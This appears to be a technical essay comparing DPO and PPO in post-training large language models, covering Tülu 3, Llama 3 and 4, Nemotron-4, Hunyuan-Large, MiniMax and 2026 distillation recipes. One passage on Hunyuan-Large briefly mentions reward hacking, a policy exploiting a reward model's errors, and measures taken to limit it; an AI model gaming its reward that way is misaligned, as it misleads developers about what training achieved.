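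It isn't clear why the MATH score fell. The settings may have been poor, since the team could do little tuning at this size and kept the DPO learning rate from the 70-billion-parameter model while doubling the batch size. The preference pairs may also have been less useful. The largest model already scored 63.4% on MATH after SFT, more than the 70-billion-parameter model scored after DPO, so preferred answers from other models may often have been no better than its own. With only one run at this size, we can't tell whether the drop came from a bad setting or a real effect of scale.

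Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) points out that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405 billion parameters than at smaller sizes. The gains were 7.4 points at 405 billion, 0.7 at 70 billion and 1.7 at 8 billion. But nearly half of the 7.4 points made up for what DPO had lost. The RLVR data also differed, because the team used only MATH problems for the largest model after finding that this worked better than GSM8K and IFEval data. From SFT to the final model, MATH scores rose by 3.9 points at 405 billion parameters and by 12.2 at 8 billion.

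As with RLVR in general, we can't tell which method is better by comparing the 1.1 points from PPO with the 2.1 points from DPO, because PPO training started from the DPO model, used only mathematics, and stopped while MATH scores were still rising.

The same page includes two other models built on Meta's pretrained 405-billion-parameter network. Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B Instruct averages 79.0 on the ten benchmarks, and Hermes 3, from Nous Research, averages 73.5. Tülu 3 was slightly ahead of Meta's version after DPO alone, without Meta's six rounds of human comparisons. However, Ai2 chose the benchmarks, which may favour its model. The best and worst of these three models are 7.2 points apart, over three times the gain from Tülu's DPO stage, so differences in data and other training choices can easily hide a difference between algorithms.

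### No standard settings for DPO

The teams behind these three models used DPO in very different ways. For NVIDIA, the table gives the ranges it searched.

| Model | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Weight of the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5, with length normalization | – |

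Meta's learning rate was 50 times Ai2's and at least 33 times NVIDIA's. Meta's $\beta$ was also at least 33 times NVIDIA's, with the same kind of summed reward. Ai2's $\beta$ is on a different scale because of length normalization.

DPO has a reputation for needing little tuning, so a team comparing it with PPO in the future might copy its DPO settings from another developer and spend its effort on PPO. Above 100 billion parameters, the copied settings could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

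### DPO with fresh answers

Meta, NVIDIA and Ai2 all prepared their pairs before each DPO stage began. Tencent came closer to online DPO with a mixture-of-experts model of 389 billion total parameters, 52 billion of them active. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes a single DPO stage that combined stored pairs with new ones. For the new pairs, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best and the worst.

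Tencent says the stored pairs made training easier to control and the combination gave better overall results, but the description of the method includes no figures. The team also added a likelihood term and used a moving average to limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors. Reward hacking is usually associated with PPO, but DPO is also prone to it when a reward model labels the answers.

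The finished model scored 81.8 on Arena-Hard and 51.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 69.3 and 39.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. The two models differ in pretraining, architecture and data, so we can't attribute the higher scores to the fresh answers. The case does show that DPO with fresh answers is practical for a model with nearly 400 billion total parameters, at least when each token uses only 52 billion of them.

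*MiniMax-01* (2025) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained a large mixture-of-experts model with two stages of SFT, then two of DPO, then one of online reinforcement learning using GRPO. To make the DPO pairs, MiniMax sampled the model's answers to each prompt at several temperatures and used its reward models to pick the best and worst.

MiniMax used sequences of up to 1,032,192 tokens in one of its DPO stages. It chose DPO partly because DPO makes it easy to construct data for such long inputs, and its GRPO stage went back to 8,192 tokens. Offline training may be particularly attractive for long inputs, since reinforcement learning would be very slow if the policy had to read a million tokens before every new answer. For Llama 3, Meta found that short examples in the DPO stage, which take less compute, did not harm the model's handling of long texts, provided that the SFT model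 already handled them well. Meta suspects that DPO takes too few steps to undo that skill.

According to *MiniMax-01*, models learn more from each sample in online training than in offline training and generalize better across subjects, but the report gives no figures for this. Reusing SFT prompts made little difference in DPO, but in online reinforcement learning the model's answers became too predictable and training stalled, so the GRPO stage needed new prompts.

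Five months later, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) described reinforcement learning as the core stage in developing the company's reasoning model. During that stage, the reward failed to rise because the generation and training software differed in numerical precision, a mismatch that offline DPO avoids.

### Llama 4 and DPO after reinforcement learning

Meta also reduced DPO's role in Llama 4, after making it central in Llama 3. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, was trained with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, and then light DPO to fix remaining faults in its answers.

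According to the post, SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and becomes less accurate in reasoning, programming and mathematics. Meta therefore used Llama models to identify easy examples in its SFT data, removed them, which cut the data by over half, and focused reinforcement learning on harder prompts.

Exploration matters because two policies with the same accuracy can differ in how much they learn from reinforcement learning. Suppose one policy solves every problem half of the time. If it writes eight answers per problem, over 99% of these groups of eight contain both correct and wrong answers, so a method like GRPO can learn from them. Suppose another policy always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. None of its groups are mixed, so GRPO learns nothing. If DPO turns the first kind of policy into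 the second, it can raise benchmark scores and still leave the model worse prepared for reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model ended up better with a DPO stage before reinforcement learning, which doesn't fit Meta's warning. But Ettinger and colleagues stopped DPO early, and a heavier DPO stage might have had the effect Meta describes. Meta didn't publish scores comparing Maverick with and without earlier DPO, so we can't tell how large that effect was.

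Meta's preference for DPO over PPO in Llama 3 is compatible with its later claim about DPO in Llama 4, although the two seem contradictory. DPO could have been better than PPO at learning from human comparisons in 2024 and still have been poor preparation for training with checkable rewards in 2025. Meta also built a new training system for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. The system made reinforcement learning about ten times as efficient as before, which weakens the earlier argument for DPO that it needed less compute.

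Meta described Behemoth while it was still in training. Meta cut 95% of the SFT data and reported that light SFT followed by large-scale reinforcement learning improved reasoning and programming more than it had for the smaller models. Meta did not mention DPO when describing the training.

### What large models use in 2026

Lambert and Timbers outline the training recipes of many recent models. In most of them, developers train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then combine their skills in one model.

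| Model | Date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | SFT, then GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Reinforcement learning for six specialists, SFT on their answers, then GRPO on mixed tasks |
| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, then distillation into one model |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images |
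| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general use |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | At least ten specialists, then distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Reinforcement learning for three specialists, SFT on their answers, then more reinforcement learning |

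None of these outlines mentions DPO or PPO by name, but they are very short. Lambert's lecture mentions DPO in the training of Nemotron 3, although that may refer to other models in the family. Xiaomi trained the specialists for MiMo Flash v2 with older recipes, which may have included preference training. So DPO is no longer central, but it may still be in use.

The distillation in the table is a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer. A specialist in the relevant subject, the teacher, then computes its own probabilities for each next token, and the student trains to minimize

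$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over its own answers. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence there is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Like PPO, this method trains on answers from the current policy, so it avoids DPO's problem of training on old answers. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas a preference label covers a pair of answers and a reward-model score covers a whole answer. It needs no preference pairs or reward model at this stage, but it requires training good teacher models first.

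RLHF and DPO share an objective that equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimal policy, $\pi^*$. In distillation, summing the token divergences over the student's own answers gives the same kind of divergence, with the teacher in place of $\pi^*$. If the teacher were the optimal policy for some reward, perfect distillation would therefore produce the policy that RLHF and DPO are both meant to produce. In practice, the teachers' quality is limited by the reinforcement learning that produced them.

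Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the spread of this method. First, combining mathematics, programming and agent tasks in one reinforcement-learning run is expensive, and eventually improving one area makes another worse. Second, separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Third, researchers have learned how to make this kind of distillation work well. These reasons concern how to combine many skills and organize a large company, so they aren't evidence about whether a model learns more from the same human preferences with DPO or with PPO.

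Closed models provide little evidence on this question. According to the survey, their developers used many stages of RLHF in 2024, but "RLHF" could refer to any of several optimizers. The public evidence may therefore omit some of the largest and most heavily tuned preference-training runs, and open-weight models may not be representative of those runs.

### Why adoption is weak evidence of quality

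Developers choose a method for many reasons besides the quality of the models it produces, so the choice of DPO for Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 in 2024, and of other methods in the recipes of 2026, doesn't show which method produces better models.

Meta could have been right to choose DPO for Llama 3 because of cost, even if a well-funded PPO run would have produced a better model.

A developer's existing software also affects which method it chooses. A team without a reinforcement-learning system has to build one before it can use PPO, while DPO needs little more than the code for SFT. A team that has already built such a system for mathematics and programming can also use it to train on human preferences, with little extra engineering work. A developer may therefore switch from DPO to reinforcement learning without changing its view of which works better.

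The tasks have also changed since 2024, when developers were mainly trying to improve chat and instruction following. Much of the training in 2026 is for long chains of reasoning and for agents that use tools. These tasks have checkable results and long answers, which favour reinforcement learning for reasons that don't apply to ordinary preference data.

Even a clear pattern of adoption is therefore only weak evidence about whether DPO matches PPO. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that large developers had an 80% chance of adopting DPO in 2024 if it matched PPO, and a 60% chance if it was slightly worse but much cheaper. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the chance that DPO matches PPO from 50% to about 57% after seeing the adoption. DPO's decline by 2026 is also weak evidence, since developers would probably have turned to reinforcement learning for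 checkable tasks whether or not DPO matched PPO.

Teams that use the same method don't provide independent evidence for it. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's pretrained Llama models, and Tencent's paper cites Meta and NVIDIA for its likelihood term. When one large company publishes a recipe that works, others have good reason to copy it without repeating the experiments behind it. Three models trained with DPO may reflect little more than one company's decision that PPO wasn't worth the resources. The scores behind that decision, even from a single PPO run, would be better evidence than ten more models trained with DPO alone.
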